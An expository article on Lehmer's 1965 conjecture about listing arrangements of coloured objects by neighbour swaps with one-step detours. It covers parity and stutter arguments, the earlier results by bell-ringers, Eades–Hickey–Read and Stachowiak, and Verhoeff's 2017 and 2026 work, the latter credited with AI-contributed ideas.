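# Lehmer's 1965 problem: listing arrangements with repeated colours by swapping neighbours

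## The question Lehmer asked in 1965

Lehmer's permutation conjecture, in combinatorics, is about listing all the orderings of a row of coloured objects by swapping neighbours. The objects can be pictured as dancers standing side by side, some in costumes of the same colour. At each step, two neighbours in different colours change places. The aim is to pass through every possible colour pattern exactly once, which some sets of costumes allow and others do not. In 1965 the American mathematician D. H. Lehmer conjectured that the dancers can always reach every pattern if they may occasionally step to a pattern and go straight back to the previous one. Tom Verhoeff, a retired mathematician and computer scientist at Eindhoven University of Technology, proved the conjecture in 2026. The central ideas of the proof came from the AI model Claude Opus 5.5.

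### Arrangements, swaps and detours

An *arrangement* is a distinct ordering of the coloured objects in the row. If digits represent colours, 01331022 is an arrangement of eight objects in four colours. The *multiplicity* of a colour is the number of times it occurs, and the *signature* is the list of multiplicities, which is (2,2,2,2) in this example. The order of the list doesn't matter here, so (2,1,2) and (2,2,1) are treated as the same signature.

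A row of n objects that all differ has n! = n × (n−1) × ⋯ × 1 orderings. If a colour occurs k times, the k! ways of shuffling its objects among themselves all look alike. Dividing by these factors leaves

n! / (k₀! k₁! k₂! ⋯)

arrangements, where k₀, k₁, k₂ and so on are the multiplicities. Signature (2,2) has 24/4 = 6 arrangements, (2,2,2) has 720/8 = 90, and (2,2,2,2) already has 40,320/16 = 2,520.

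A *neighbour swap* exchanges two adjacent objects of different colours. (Exchanging two of the same colour would not change the arrangement.) Five neighbour swaps are possible in 01331022, one at each place where two different colours touch. The *neighbour-swap graph* of a signature S, written G(S), has a point for every arrangement, and a line joins two points when a single neighbour swap turns one arrangement into the other. A sequence of neighbour swaps is then a route along the lines of this graph.

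A *Hamiltonian path* visits every point of a graph exactly once, and a *Hamiltonian cycle* also returns along a line of the graph from the last point to the first. Listing every arrangement exactly once using only neighbour swaps means finding a Hamiltonian path in G(S). Ko put the task in this form in a 1986 master's thesis at the University of Victoria, *Generation of Permutations of Multisets*, and noted that such a path does not always exist.

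Lehmer allowed the route to make *detours*, which he called spurs. A detour is a step from the route to an arrangement that lies off it, and straight back. *A proof of Lehmer's permutation conjecture for neighbor-swap graphs* (Verhoeff, 2026) defines a *Lehmer path* as a path that visits every point of G(S) exactly once, except the starting points of detours, which it visits twice.

The definition allows only detours of one step, and at most one from each point. Without these limits there would be nothing to prove, because G(S) is connected and a route that could double back freely would reach every arrangement. Many graphs have no route that keeps to the limits. One example is a graph with three arms of two lines each, meeting at a common point. A route can run in along one arm and out along another, but the far end of the third arm is then two steps away, so no detour can reach it. Lehmer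 conjectured that every neighbour-swap graph has a route that meets the definition.

### Two objects of each of two colours

The smallest signature that needs a detour is (2,2). It has six arrangements, and every line of its graph appears in this table:

| Arrangement | Arrangements one neighbour swap away |
|---|---|
| 0011 | 0101 |
| 0101 | 0011, 1001, 0110 |
| 1001 | 0101, 1010 |
| 0110 | 0101, 1010 |
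| 1010 | 1001, 0110, 1100 |
| 1100 | 1010 |

Four of the arrangements, 0101, 1001, 1010 and 0110, form a square in that order. A single line joins 0011 to the square at 0101, and another joins 1100 at the opposite corner, 1010.

Every point on a Hamiltonian path except the two ends needs at least two lines, one to enter by and one to leave by. The points 0011 and 1100 have only one line each, so they would have to be the ends. The path would then begin 0011, 0101 and finish 1010, 1100, and it would have to visit both 1001 and 0110 in between. But 1001 and 0110 are opposite corners of the square, with no line between them, so the path can visit only one of them on its way from 0101 to 1010, and no Hamiltonian path exists.

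Allowing detours removes the difficulty. One round trip starts at 0101, goes to 0011 and back, continues through 1001 to 1010, goes to 1100 and back, and returns through 0110 to 0101. It takes eight swaps and contains two detours. No round trip can have fewer detours, because a closed route can visit each hanging arrangement only by doubling back. A route that does not have to return to its start can begin at a hanging arrangement and needs only one detour: 0011, 0101, 1001, 1010, 1100, 1010, 0110.

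The same count works for larger rows. If a round trip covers M arrangements with d detours, the main loop takes M − d swaps and each detour adds two, for a total of M + d. The Dutch news site IO+ printed Verhoeff's drawing of such a trip for six dancers in three colours, two of each. According to IO+'s *How a mathematician watched AI grow from servant to grandmaster* (2026), the row returns to its starting arrangement after 96 steps, including six detours, which matches the formula because there are 90 arrangements. The arrangements that cause the trouble in (2,2) are made of equal pairs, 0011 and 1100, and a parity argument shows that arrangements of this type are also the obstacle for larger signatures.

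### When all the objects differ

In the seventeenth century, English bell-ringers solved the case in which every dancer wears a different colour. They wanted to ring their bells in every possible order without repeating any. A heavy bell swinging on a wheel cannot change its timing by much, so it can move at most one place in the order from one round to the next. The ringers' method, called "plain changes", swaps one pair of neighbouring bells at a time. Computer scientists now call it the Steinhaus–Johnson–Trotter algorithm, after three mathematicians who rediscovered it around 1960.

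The method builds the list for n objects from the list for n − 1. The new object starts at the right-hand end of the first row of the shorter list and moves left one place at a time until it reaches the left-hand end. Two of the other objects then make the next swap in the shorter list, and the new object moves back to the right. These steps repeat, with the new object sweeping left and right in turn, until the shorter list runs out.

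For three objects, the shorter list is 12, 21. Object 3 moves left through 12, giving 123, 132, 312. Swapping objects 1 and 2 then gives 321, and object 3 moves right, giving 231 and 213. All six orderings have now appeared. Swapping the first two objects of 213 gives 123 again, so the list forms a Hamiltonian cycle.

This works for any n for two reasons. First, each ordering of the new row combines an ordering of the old objects with a place for the new one, and the sweeps run through every such combination once. Second, the new object is at an end of the row whenever two old objects swap, so old objects that were neighbours in the shorter row are still neighbours in the longer one. The closing step also carries over from one size to the next because, when n is at least three, the shorter list has an even number of rows, which brings the new object back to the right-hand end where it began.

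With four objects, the graph has 24 points, each joined to three others. It can be drawn as a truncated octahedron, a solid with six square faces and eight hexagonal ones. The computer scientist Donald Knuth printed this graph in *The Art of Computer Programming*, in a passage that the book site InformIT reproduces. The ringers' method follows the edges of the solid, visiting each corner once.

The method no longer works when colours repeat. If object 3 has the same colour as object 2, the list for three objects becomes 122, 122, 212, 221, 221, 212. Two of its five steps exchange identical objects and change nothing, and every arrangement appears twice. In general, each arrangement appears k₀! k₁! ⋯ times, once for every way of ordering the objects of each colour among themselves.

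Striking out every repeat repairs the list in some cases but not all. It works for the three objects above, leaving 122, 212, 221, but fails for (2,2). If objects 1 and 2 in the ringers' list for four objects are coloured 0 and objects 3 and 4 are coloured 1, the six arrangements first appear in the order 0011, 0101, 1001, 1010, 0110, 1100. Every step is a neighbour swap except the last, from 0110 to 1100, which swaps the first and third objects.

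A better idea is to keep the sweep and apply it to the colours that occur once. Signature (2,1) has the three arrangements 001, 010, 100, already in a line. Sweep a single object 2 through them and the result is

0012, 0021, 0201, 2001, 2010, 0210, 0120, 0102, 1002, 1020, 1200, 2100,

which lists all twelve arrangements of (2,1,1) by neighbour swaps with no repetition. So a repeated colour does not by itself rule out a Hamiltonian path. But the sweep needs a list for the smaller row to start from. To reach (2,2,1) in the same manner one would sweep a single object through a list for (2,2), and there is no such list; nor does any other method help, because (2,2,1), with its thirty arrangements, has no Hamiltonian path at all. Sweeping two like-coloured objects together is no way out either. The places they can occupy among two others form the graph of (2,2) over again.

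### Why anyone wants such a list

A computer program that has to examine every arrangement of a set of objects saves work if each arrangement differs little from the one before. Suppose the objects are jobs waiting for a single machine, with jobs of the same kind in the same colour, and the program wants the total of their finishing times. When two neighbouring jobs change places, the jobs before them are unaffected, and so are the jobs after them, since the pair takes as long in either order. The only part of the total that changes is the finishing time of whichever job in the pair runs first, so the program can correct the total with one subtraction and one addition instead of recalculating it. Small changes also let hardware use less energy, because fewer stored values flip at each step. Cryptology also uses lists of this kind.

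Ko also had an application to trees in mind. In computer science, a tree is a branching diagram with a root at the top, and it can be coded as a row of numbers that records how many branches leave each node. Two trees whose codes differ by a neighbour swap have nearly the same shape. Listing the codes by neighbour swaps would therefore list the trees so that each differs only slightly from the last, but Ko found that no such list exists for many combinations of branch counts.

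Repeated colours cause difficulty in Lehmer's problem only because the swapped objects must be neighbours. Ko's thesis contains an algorithm that lists the arrangements of any signature by exchanging two objects at each step, whether or not they are neighbours. The average time per arrangement is constant, however long the row is. For (2,2) a rule of this type produces 0011, 0110, 0101, 1100, 1010, 1001. Three of the five exchanges are between neighbours, and the other two let the list continue where neighbour swaps fail. *Generating permutations of a bag by interchanges* (Ko and Ruskey, 1992), published in *Information Processing Letters*, gives algorithms for the same task (a "bag" is a collection with repeats).

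### Lehmer's article and Knuth's exercise

Lehmer raised the question in "Permutation by Adjacent Interchanges", an eleven-page article in the *American Mathematical Monthly* of February 1965. It appeared in a separate part of that month's issue on computers and computing, which suggests why Lehmer was interested. Generating all permutations by computer was an active subject at the time, and Lehmer had surveyed it in 1960 in "Teaching combinatorial tricks to a computer". *Generation of permutations by transposition* (Wells, 1961) cites that survey and adds another method. By the late 1970s, more than thirty algorithms had been published for objects that all differ. An adjacent interchange is about the smallest change a program can make to a row, so it was natural to ask which arrangements a program could list using only such interchanges when some objects repeat.

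Lehmer called such a route an "imperfect" Hamiltonian path and conjectured that every neighbour-swap graph has one. Verhoeff points out that Lehmer did not specify which arrangements the detours should reach or require as few detours as possible. IO+ described the detours as "predetermined", which fits the sharper version Verhoeff formulated in 2017 better than Lehmer's own. Anyone trying to prove the 1965 conjecture may choose detours that suit the construction, but must make that choice first, with no guidance from the conjecture on what a good choice would be.

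Knuth brought the question to a wider public in *The Art of Computer Programming*, the standard reference on the analysis of algorithms. It is exercise 53 in section 7.2.1.3, on generating combinations. Knuth rated it M46. The M stands for mathematical content, and 46, on a difficulty scale that ends at 50, is in the range for unsolved research problems.

A related exercise gives a sense of the scale. It permits two moves on a permutation of the numbers 1 to n: rotating the whole row to the left and swapping the first two entries. In a 1975 textbook, Albert Nijenhuis and Herbert Wilf asked whether these moves suffice to run through every permutation once. Knuth rated the search for a closed route, for odd n, at 48. Sawada and Williams settled Nijenhuis and Wilf's question after forty years in *A Hamilton Path for the Sigma-Tau Problem*, with a simple rule that produces each permutation from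 the previous one. Questions like this are easy to explain but can stay open for decades, and a high rating from Knuth has not meant that the answer must be long.

### A row of people on a stage

Verhoeff came to the problem through dance. At the opening ceremony of the 2009 International Mathematical Olympiad in Germany, a row of participants stood on the stage, and it struck Verhoeff, a modern dance enthusiast, that "permuting a row of people is almost a dance already", according to *Lehmer's theorem on the move* in Cursor, the news site of Eindhoven University of Technology. Three years later Verhoeff led a workshop at Bridges, an annual conference on mathematics and the arts. Verhoeff (2012), in *Combinatorial Choreography*, describes the workshop's simplest exercise, in which three people stand side by side and show all six of their orderings by swapping neighbours five times, making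 each swap as artistic as they like. The orderings follow the ringers' list for three bells.

The question is harder when some dancers wear the same costume, because the audience sees only colours and can't tell those dancers apart. A choreographer who wants every colour pattern to appear exactly once needs a Hamiltonian path in G(S). For many sets of costumes no such path exists, and the choreographer has to use Lehmer's version, in which two dancers occasionally swap and immediately swap back.

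In 2019, Verhoeff and the choreographer Roos van Berkel staged the conjecture as *Lehmer's Dance*, a lecture performance with six dancers that lasted about as long as a school lesson. They made it for the twenty-fifth anniversary of the Dutch National Mathematics Days, a gathering of schoolteachers in Veldhoven, where it had an audience of 750. Van Berkel told Cursor that the mathematical rules determine what has to change but not the direction, distance or timing of a swap, and that objects or musical tones can be swapped as well as people. Verhoeff was still running the exercise in 2025, when the programme in Bridges' *Dance FD activities* (2025) included fifteen minutes of "Embodied Permutations", in which the participants are the items and change places with their neighbours.

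## Why some collections cannot be listed without detours

Neither (2,2) nor (2,2,1) has a Hamiltonian path, and a count over the whole graph explains both cases. In (2,2), the trouble seems to come from 0011 and 1100, which are each joined to only one other arrangement. But (2,2,1) has no such arrangements, because a row with three or more colours has at least two places where different colours touch, and so at least two possible swaps.

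### Even and odd arrangements

Numbers again stand for the colours. An *inversion* is a pair of objects, neighbours or not, in which the left one has the larger number. The arrangement 0011 has no inversions, 0101 has one (the 1 in second place and the 0 in third), and 1100 has four, because each 1 is to the left of both 0s.

A neighbour swap changes the number of inversions by exactly one. The two swapped objects stay on the same side of every other object, so only their order relative to each other changes, and that pair either becomes an inversion or stops being one. In Knuth's drawing of the 24 orderings of four different objects, which InformIT reproduces, each step down inverts one more pair, so the number of inversions in an ordering equals the number of steps down to it from 1234.

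An arrangement is *even* if its number of inversions is even, and *odd* otherwise. Every line of G(S) joins an even arrangement to an odd one (graph theorists call such a graph bipartite), so a route alternates between the two kinds. A Hamiltonian cycle therefore needs equally many even and odd arrangements. A Hamiltonian path also allows the two counts to differ by one, in which case it starts and ends on the more numerous kind.

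Signature (2,2) has four even arrangements, 0011, 1001, 0110 and 1100, and two odd ones, 0101 and 1010. A route that visits each odd arrangement once can visit at most three even ones, one before the first odd arrangement, one between the two and one after the second, so one even arrangement is left over. Signature (2,1,2), which is (2,2,1) with its colours reordered, has 16 even arrangements and 14 odd ones. Such a route can then visit at most 15 even arrangements, so again one is left over and there is no Hamiltonian path.

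### Dominoes and stutters

The two kinds can be told apart without listing anything. Divide each row into pairs called *dominoes*, with positions 1 and 2 forming the first, positions 3 and 4 the second, and so on. If the length is odd, the last object stands alone. A domino is a *double* if its two colours are equal and *mixed* if they differ. A *stutter* is an arrangement whose dominoes are all doubles, such as 0011 or 22110. The arrangement 0110 is not a stutter, even though its two middle objects have the same colour, because its dominoes, 01 and 10, are both mixed.

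Every arrangement that is not a stutter has a first mixed domino. Swapping the two objects in it changes the number of inversions by one, so an even arrangement becomes odd and an odd one becomes even. The swapped domino is still the first mixed one, so swapping its objects again restores the original arrangement. The non-stutters therefore form pairs, each with one even and one odd member. In (2,2) the pairs are 0101 with 1001, and 1010 with 0110.

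Only the stutters remain, and they are all even. Two doubles of different colours contain four pairs of objects with one object from each double. All four are inversions if the double with the larger number comes first, and none are if it comes second. A double and the single object at the end of an odd row likewise contribute either two inversions or none. The total is even in every case. It follows that

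number of even arrangements − number of odd arrangements = number of stutters.

Verhoeff credits this pairing to Frank Ruskey, who supervised Ko's thesis. It is part of the wider study of orderings in which some objects must come before others. In *Some Remarks on Sign-Balanced and Maj-Balanced Posets*, Stanley (2004) names Ruskey as the first to ask when a collection with such rules has as many even orderings as odd ones. Ruskey's basic theorem covers collections in which every object either can come first or must come after at least two objects that can. The first two objects in any permitted ordering can then both come first, so swapping them gives another permitted ordering of the opposite parity.

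Rows with repeated colours fit this setting if we number the objects of each colour and require them to appear in numerical order. Every arrangement then corresponds to one permitted ordering. But the only object that must precede the second object of a colour is the first, so the theorem's condition fails. The first two objects in the row may share a colour, in which case swapping them doesn't change the arrangement. Looking for the first mixed domino avoids this problem for every arrangement except the stutters.

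Ko reached the same count in 1986 by splitting the arrangements according to their first object. That object forms an inversion with every smaller-numbered object in the rest of the row, whatever their order, so the arrangements starting with a given colour have the same surplus as the shorter row behind them, apart from a possible change of sign. For (2,2), putting 0 first adds no inversions and leaves (1,2), which has a surplus of one. Putting 1 first adds two inversions and leaves (2,1), which also has a surplus of one, so the total is two. Ko solved the resulting recurrence for all signatures by induction. The pairing gives the same number and also identifies a set of arrangements that accounts for it.

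### How many stutters there are

A stutter consists of doubles and at most one single object, so a signature with two or more odd multiplicities has no stutters and has as many even arrangements as odd ones.

If at most one multiplicity is odd, replace each double by one object of its colour and drop the single object at the end, if there is one. Its colour is no extra choice, because it must be the one with the odd multiplicity. The result is an arrangement of the halved signature, in which every multiplicity has been divided by two and rounded down. Every arrangement of the halved signature comes from exactly one stutter. With h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on for the halved multiplicities, the number of stutters is

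(h₀ + h₁ + h₂ + ⋯)! / (h₀! h₁! h₂! ⋯).

For (2,1,2) the halved signature is (1,0,1), which has two arrangements, so there are two stutters, 00221 and 22001. For (2,2,2) the halved signature is (1,1,1), which has six arrangements. The table gives the count for these and a few other signatures.

| Signature | Arrangements | Even | Odd | Stutters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2,1,1) | 12 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| (2,2) | 6 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
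| (2,1,2) | 30 | 16 | 14 | 2 |
| (2,2,2) | 90 | 48 | 42 | 6 |
| (4,2,3) | 1,260 | 636 | 624 | 12 |
| (2,2,2,2) | 2,520 | 1,272 | 1,248 | 24 |

Stutters quickly become rare. They make up a third of the arrangements for (2,2), a fifteenth for (2,2,2) and less than a hundredth for (2,2,2,2).

A Hamiltonian path can exist only if there is at most one stutter. When at most one multiplicity is odd, there is exactly one stutter only if halving the signature leaves a single colour. The row then has just one colour, or an even number of objects of one colour and a single object of another. In the second case the graph is a line, and following it moves the single object from one end of the row to the other. All other signatures with at most one odd multiplicity have at least two stutters and so no Hamiltonian path. In Ko's equivalent statement, no listing by neighbour swaps exists if at least two colours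 occur more than once and at most one colour occurs an odd number of times.

### The fewest possible detours

The same count gives a lower bound on the number of detours. Removing the detours from a round trip leaves a closed loop that alternates between even and odd arrangements, so the loop contains equally many of each. The whole surplus of even arrangements must therefore lie at the far ends of the detours. Each detour reaches one arrangement, so there are at least as many detours as stutters.

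An open route can have one fewer detour. If the path left after removing the detours begins and ends on even arrangements, it contains one more even arrangement than odd ones. The detours must account for the rest of the surplus, so the minimum number of detours is the number of stutters minus one.

Signature (2,2) has two stutters, so a round trip needs at least two detours and an open route needs at least one. The two routes described earlier for this signature meet these bounds. Without its detour, the open route contains three even arrangements and two odd ones. It starts at the stutter 0011, which saves a detour because the route doesn't have to go there and back.

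A route that meets the lower bound can make detours only to even arrangements, but the count does not require these to be stutters. In (2,2) a round trip must make its detours to the stutters. In (2,2,2), however, the stutter 001122 has two neighbours, 010122 and 001212, so a route could enter by one and leave by the other. Any six of the 48 even arrangements would satisfy the count as far ends of the detours, and most of those choices have no obvious pattern to work with.

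### Leaving the stutters out

In 2017, Verhoeff proposed always sending the detours to the stutters. The task is then to find a route through the *non-stutter graph* N(S), which is G(S) with the stutters and their lines removed. This graph always passes the parity test because Ruskey's pairing covers exactly the non-stutters. The plan gives a Lehmer path only if each stutter is next to a non-stutter and no two detours start from the same arrangement.

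The first requirement is easy to check. A stutter with at least two colours has either two adjacent dominoes of different colours or a last domino that differs in colour from the single object at the end. Swapping the two objects on either side of that boundary gives a non-stutter. In 0011, for example, this swap turns the dominoes 00 and 11 into 01 and 01.

The second requirement holds because any two stutters are at least four swaps apart. If we number the objects of each colour from left to right, the numbering stays correct after every swap, because neighbour swaps never exchange two objects of the same colour. Each swap reverses the order of exactly one pair of objects. In every stutter, the first two objects of a colour form its first double, the next two form its second double, and so on, so two different stutters contain the same doubles in a different order. Getting from one to the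 other therefore requires reversing the order of at least one pair of doubles. This reverses four pairs of objects, which takes at least four swaps. If a non-stutter touched two stutters, they would be only two swaps apart, so no non-stutter can touch two.

Given a Hamiltonian path or cycle of N(S), we can now assign each stutter to a neighbouring non-stutter and add a detour there. No point receives more than one detour, so the result is a Lehmer path. A cycle gives a round trip with the fewest possible detours. An open route can have one fewer if it starts at a stutter, steps onto the cycle and follows it round, stopping just before the cycle would close.

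Verhoeff's 2026 article gives, in compact form, a Hamiltonian cycle for the non-stutter graph of (2,2,2), which has 84 points. The first third of the cycle is a path of 28 arrangements that begins 001212, 002112, 002121 and ends at 121020. Changing every 0 to 1, every 1 to 2 and every 2 to 0 turns this path into the second third, which begins at 112020, one swap away from 121020. Applying the same change to the second third gives the last third, whose final arrangement is one swap from 001212.

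The first third of the cycle has two detours, from 001212 to 001122 and from 002121 to 002211. Changing the colours gives the detours to the other four stutters. The cycle has 84 steps and each detour adds two, so the six-dancer routine has 96 steps. An open route that starts at 001122 and goes round the same cycle needs only five detours and takes 94 steps. The decorated edition of Verhoeff's article shows a longer example, for the signature (4,2,3), across the top of every page. It is a braid in three colours, with one strand for each object and one crossing for each swap. The braid has 1,272 crossings, one for each of the 1,248 non-stutters and two for each of the twelve detours.

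### The sharper conjecture

The reduction led Verhoeff to a new conjecture, in which the stutters take the place of Lehmer's unspecified detours. It states that for every signature S with at least two colours, N(S) has a Hamiltonian cycle, except in two families:

- signatures with exactly two colours, at least one of which occurs an odd number of times;
- signatures of the form (2k,1,1), with an even number of objects of one colour and one object each of two others.

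In both families N(S) has a Hamiltonian path, which is enough for Lehmer's conjecture.

This conjecture implies Lehmer's, but not the reverse, because it also specifies where the detours go and, outside the exceptions, requires the route to close. If some non-stutter graph had turned out to have no Hamiltonian path, a Lehmer path might still have existed with detours to other arrangements. Signatures with two or more odd multiplicities have no stutters, so N(S) is the whole graph G(S) and the conjecture concerns exact listings, without detours.

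The two-colour family has no Hamiltonian cycles. The arrangements with all objects of one colour on the left and all of the other on the right have only one neighbour each. If both multiplicities are even, these two arrangements are stutters and drop out of N(S). If at least one is odd, at least one of the two stays in N(S). In (3,2), for example, 00011 has the dominoes 00 and 01, so it is not a stutter. It has only one line, so no cycle can enter and leave it by different lines.

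### Why (2k,1,1) has no round trip

In the other family, with signature (2k,1,1), the obstacle is harder to see. Two multiplicities are odd, so there are no stutters, and the even and odd arrangements are equal in number. Every arrangement has at least two neighbours. The graph has a Hamiltonian path for every k, and the list of twelve arrangements of (2,1,1) given earlier is one. But Grzegorz Stachowiak proved in 1992 that the graph never has a Hamiltonian cycle.

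Let 0 be the colour that occurs 2k times, and let 1 and 2 be the colours that occur once. The arrangements split into two halves, depending on whether 1 is to the left or right of 2. A route can cross between the halves only by swapping 1 and 2 when they are neighbours. Any number of the 2k zeros, from none to all, can then be to their left, so only 2k + 1 lines join the halves.

Verhoeff's 2017 article argued that no cycle exists because the number of these lines is odd, while a cycle must cross between the halves an even number of times to return to its starting half. Both facts are true, but they do not rule out a cycle, which could cross 2k times and leave one line unused.

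The 2026 article closes this gap by counting even and odd arrangements within one half. In the half where 1 stands to the left of 2, recolouring the 2 as a second 1 turns each arrangement into an arrangement of (2k,2), and every arrangement of (2k,2) arises exactly once. The number of inversions stays the same, because neither a 1 to the left of a 2 nor a pair of 1s forms an inversion. This half therefore has the same surplus of even arrangements as (2k,2). That surplus equals the number of arrangements of the halved signature (k,1), which is k + 1. The other half has an equal surplus of odd arrangements, so the two surpluses cancel in the graph as a whole.

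A crossing is possible from an arrangement in the first half only if 1 and 2 are side by side. Every zero to their right then forms one inversion with the 1 and another with the 2, so the number of inversions is even.

A Hamiltonian cycle would pass through this half in separate pieces, entering and leaving each by a crossing. Each piece would alternate between even and odd arrangements, beginning and ending with an even one, so it would contain exactly one more even arrangement than odd ones. To account for the surplus of k + 1 even arrangements, the cycle would need k + 1 pieces. That would take 2k + 2 crossings, but there are only 2k + 1 lines.

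For (2,1,1), each half has six arrangements, and three lines join the halves. A cycle that used two of these lines would pass through the first half in a single path, which allows a surplus of at most one. The surplus is two, so a cycle would need four crossings, which is impossible with only three lines.

An open path needs one crossing fewer because it can start in one half and finish in the other. With 2k + 1 crossings, it has k + 1 pieces in each half, exactly as many as the surplus requires. For example, the list for (2,1,1) starts at 0012, uses all three lines between the halves and ends at 2100.

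## The cases settled by 2017

When Verhoeff stated the sharper conjecture in 2017, only one type of signature was still open. The ringers' list covered rows in which all the objects differ. Peter Eades, Michael Hickey and Ronald Read had settled the case of two colours with odd multiplicities in 1984, and Stachowiak's 1992 theorem covered three or more colours with at least two odd multiplicities. Verhoeff's 2017 article completed the two-colour case. The table follows the attributions in Verhoeff's 2026 article, except in the first row, whose case Stachowiak's theorem also covers.

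| Signature | What exists | Who proved it |
|---|---|---|
| Three or more objects, all different | Hamiltonian cycle | English bell-ringers, 17th century |
| Two colours, both multiplicities odd | Hamiltonian path, no cycle | Eades, Hickey and Read, 1984 |
| Two colours, one multiplicity odd | Path through the non-stutters, no cycle; detours reach the stutters | Verhoeff, 2017 |
| Two colours, both multiplicities even | Cycle through the non-stutters; detours reach the stutters | Verhoeff, 2017 |
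| (2k,1,1) | Hamiltonian path, no cycle | Stachowiak, 1992 |
| Any other signature with three or more colours and at least two odd multiplicities | Hamiltonian cycle | Stachowiak, 1992 |
| Three or more colours, at most one odd multiplicity | Open in 2017 | – |

If one of two colours occurs only once, G(S) is a line and no detours are needed. For the open type in the last row, Verhoeff had a set of separate cycles that together cover the non-stutters, but no way to join them all.

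### Merging two cycles

The proofs for repeated colours build long routes by joining shorter ones, mostly in the same way. Two cycles in G(S) with no arrangement in common may have *parallel edges*. An *edge* (a line of the graph) from a to b in one cycle is parallel to an edge from c to d in the other if G(S) also has edges from a to c and from b to d, so that the four arrangements form a square.

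Removing the edge from a to b turns its cycle into a path from a to b through the same arrangements. Removing the edge from c to d likewise turns the other cycle into a path from c to d. The *cross edges*, from a to c and from b to d, then join the two paths into a single cycle through the arrangements of both. A path and a cycle merge in the same way, and the resulting path keeps the original path's two ends. Verhoeff credits this technique to Stachowiak's 1992 paper.

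Squares are common in G(S) because two swaps that involve four different positions can happen in either order. For example, swapping the first two objects of 01001 and the last two gives 10010, passing through 10001 or 01010 depending on which swap comes first. So if a proof groups the arrangements by their last object, a swap near the front of an arrangement ending in 01 is parallel to the same swap in the otherwise identical arrangement ending in 10.

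Cycles can be merged only at edges they use. A Hamiltonian cycle uses two edges at each arrangement, and we can know that a cycle exists without knowing which two. One remedy is to prove the stronger statement that some Hamiltonian cycle uses a particular edge. Another is to find an arrangement with only two neighbours, because every Hamiltonian cycle must use both edges there. Verhoeff's two-colour proof prescribes edges in advance, while Stachowiak's construction can rely on arrangements with two neighbours.

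### Two colours before 2017

If the two colours are written as 0 and 1, listing their arrangements amounts to listing all the ways to choose k positions out of n for the 1s. Computer scientists had such lists well before 1984. In 1973, Tang and Liu started from the reflected Gray code, a list of all rows of n binary digits in which one digit changes at each step, and kept only the rows with k 1s. Consecutive rows in the shortened list differ by exchanging one 0 and one 1, which need not be neighbours. With two of each digit, this gives the list quoted earlier for Ko's exchanges.

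Eades, Hickey and Read studied arrangements of 0s and 1s, allowing only swaps of neighbouring entries. They proved that a Hamiltonian path exists if the number of 0s and the number of 1s are both odd, and that otherwise one exists only in the trivial cases where a colour occurs at most once. The path must run between the arrangement with all the 0s first and the one with all the 1s first, since only one swap can change each of these.

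Hough and Ruskey, in *An Efficient Implementation of the Eades, Hickey, Read Adjacent Interchange Combination Generation*, credit three groups with independent proofs. Buck and Wiedemann also published theirs in 1984. Their 1980 report for the Institute for Defense Analyses already contained two efficient programs, written in a little-known language, IDAL. Ruskey's proof appeared in 1988. Each of the three proofs breaks the graph into parts in a different way.

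Eades, Hickey and Read split the arrangements by their first two objects. For a row of five 1s and three 0s, their list begins with the arrangements that start with 11 and ends with those that start with 00. The remaining six objects have signature (3,3) in the first case and (5,1) in the second, so the induction already supplies a path for each.

The arrangements starting with 10 or 01 come in between, and they are harder. Behind either pair is a row of four 1s and two 0s, whose graph has no Hamiltonian path. But its fifteen arrangements can be laid out as a comb. The spine is the path

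011110, 101110, 101101, 011101, 011011, 101011, 100111, 010111,

and the other seven arrangements hang from it in teeth. The longest tooth starts at 101110 and continues 110110, 111010, 111100. In a single comb, a route that went down a tooth would be stuck at the tip. Here there are two copies of the comb, one behind 10 and one behind 01. The route can go down a tooth in one copy, cross to the other copy by swapping the first two objects of the whole row, and come back up the same tooth.

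This proof did not include an explicit algorithm, and a 1985 implementation by Carkeet and Eades needed exponential storage. Hough and Ruskey found a version whose storage is proportional to the length of the row. On average, it calls its main procedure fewer than one and a half times per arrangement.

### Verhoeff's proof for two colours

If at least one multiplicity is even, the aim becomes a route through N(S) with detours to the stutters. Verhoeff's 2017 proof uses a single induction on the length of the row to cover all two-colour signatures, including the odd–odd ones that Eades, Hickey and Read had already settled. Proving the cases together is convenient because they depend on one another.

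Let a be the number of 0s and b the number of 1s, and write 0ᵃ for a run of a 0s. The induction uses these statements:

- If a and b are both odd, G(a,b) has a Hamiltonian path from 0ᵃ1ᵇ to 1ᵇ0ᵃ.
- If a is odd and b is even, N(a,b) has a Hamiltonian path from 0ᵃ1ᵇ to 1ᵇ⁻¹0ᵃ1.
- If a and b are both even, N(a,b) has a Hamiltonian cycle that uses the edge between 1ᵇ⁻²010ᵃ⁻¹1 and 1ᵇ⁻¹0ᵃ1. It also uses the corresponding edge with the roles of the two colours exchanged.

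Exchanging the colours also takes care of signatures with a even and b odd.

**One odd multiplicity.** Let a be odd and b even, and sort the arrangements by their last object. Those ending in 1 have a zeros and b − 1 ones before it, both odd, so the induction gives a Hamiltonian path. Those ending in 0 have a − 1 zeros and b ones before it, both even, so the induction gives a cycle through the non-stutters. (If a is 1, only a stutter can precede a final 0, and the path alone is enough.) The path ends at 1ᵇ⁻¹0ᵃ, which has only one neighbour, so we know the path's last edge. With a 1 added at the end of each row, that edge is parallel to the prescribed edge of the cycle with a 0 added, so the path and the cycle merge.

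For (3,2), the arrangements ending in 1 form the path

00011, 00101, 01001, 10001.

Those ending in 0 contain the square 01010, 10010, 10100, 01100, which is the square of (2,2) with a 0 added. The last edge of the path, from 01001 to 10001, is parallel to the edge from 01010 to 10010. Replacing these two edges by the cross edges gives

00011, 00101, 01001, 01010, 01100, 10100, 10010, 10001.

The two remaining arrangements are the stutters 00110 and 11000. A detour from 00101 reaches 00110, and one from 10100 reaches 11000, so the whole route takes eleven swaps. A route that may end on a stutter can need one fewer detour. The path 00011, 00101, 01001, 10001, 10010, 01010, 01100, 10100, 11000 ends on a stutter and misses only 00110, which is one swap from 00101.

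When the signature consists of two even multiplicities, grouping the arrangements by their last object gives two shorter signatures, each with one odd multiplicity and therefore a path. Swapping the last two objects in the row turns the two ends of one path into the two ends of the other, so the paths join into a cycle.

For (4,2), the path with a final 1 is 100001, 010001, 001001, 000101. The path with a final 0 is the (3,2) list above with a 0 added to every row. Together they form the cycle

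100001, 010001, 001001, 000101, 000110, 001010, 010010, 010100, 011000, 101000, 100100, 100010,

which contains all twelve non-stutters. With three detours, to 000011, 001100 and 110000, it becomes a round trip of eighteen swaps through all fifteen arrangements.

The step from 100001 to 010001 is the prescribed edge that the proof for (5,2) will need. It must appear because 10000 has only one neighbour in the graph of the shorter row, so a path that starts there has to begin with that step. The induction keeps producing the edges it needs in this way.

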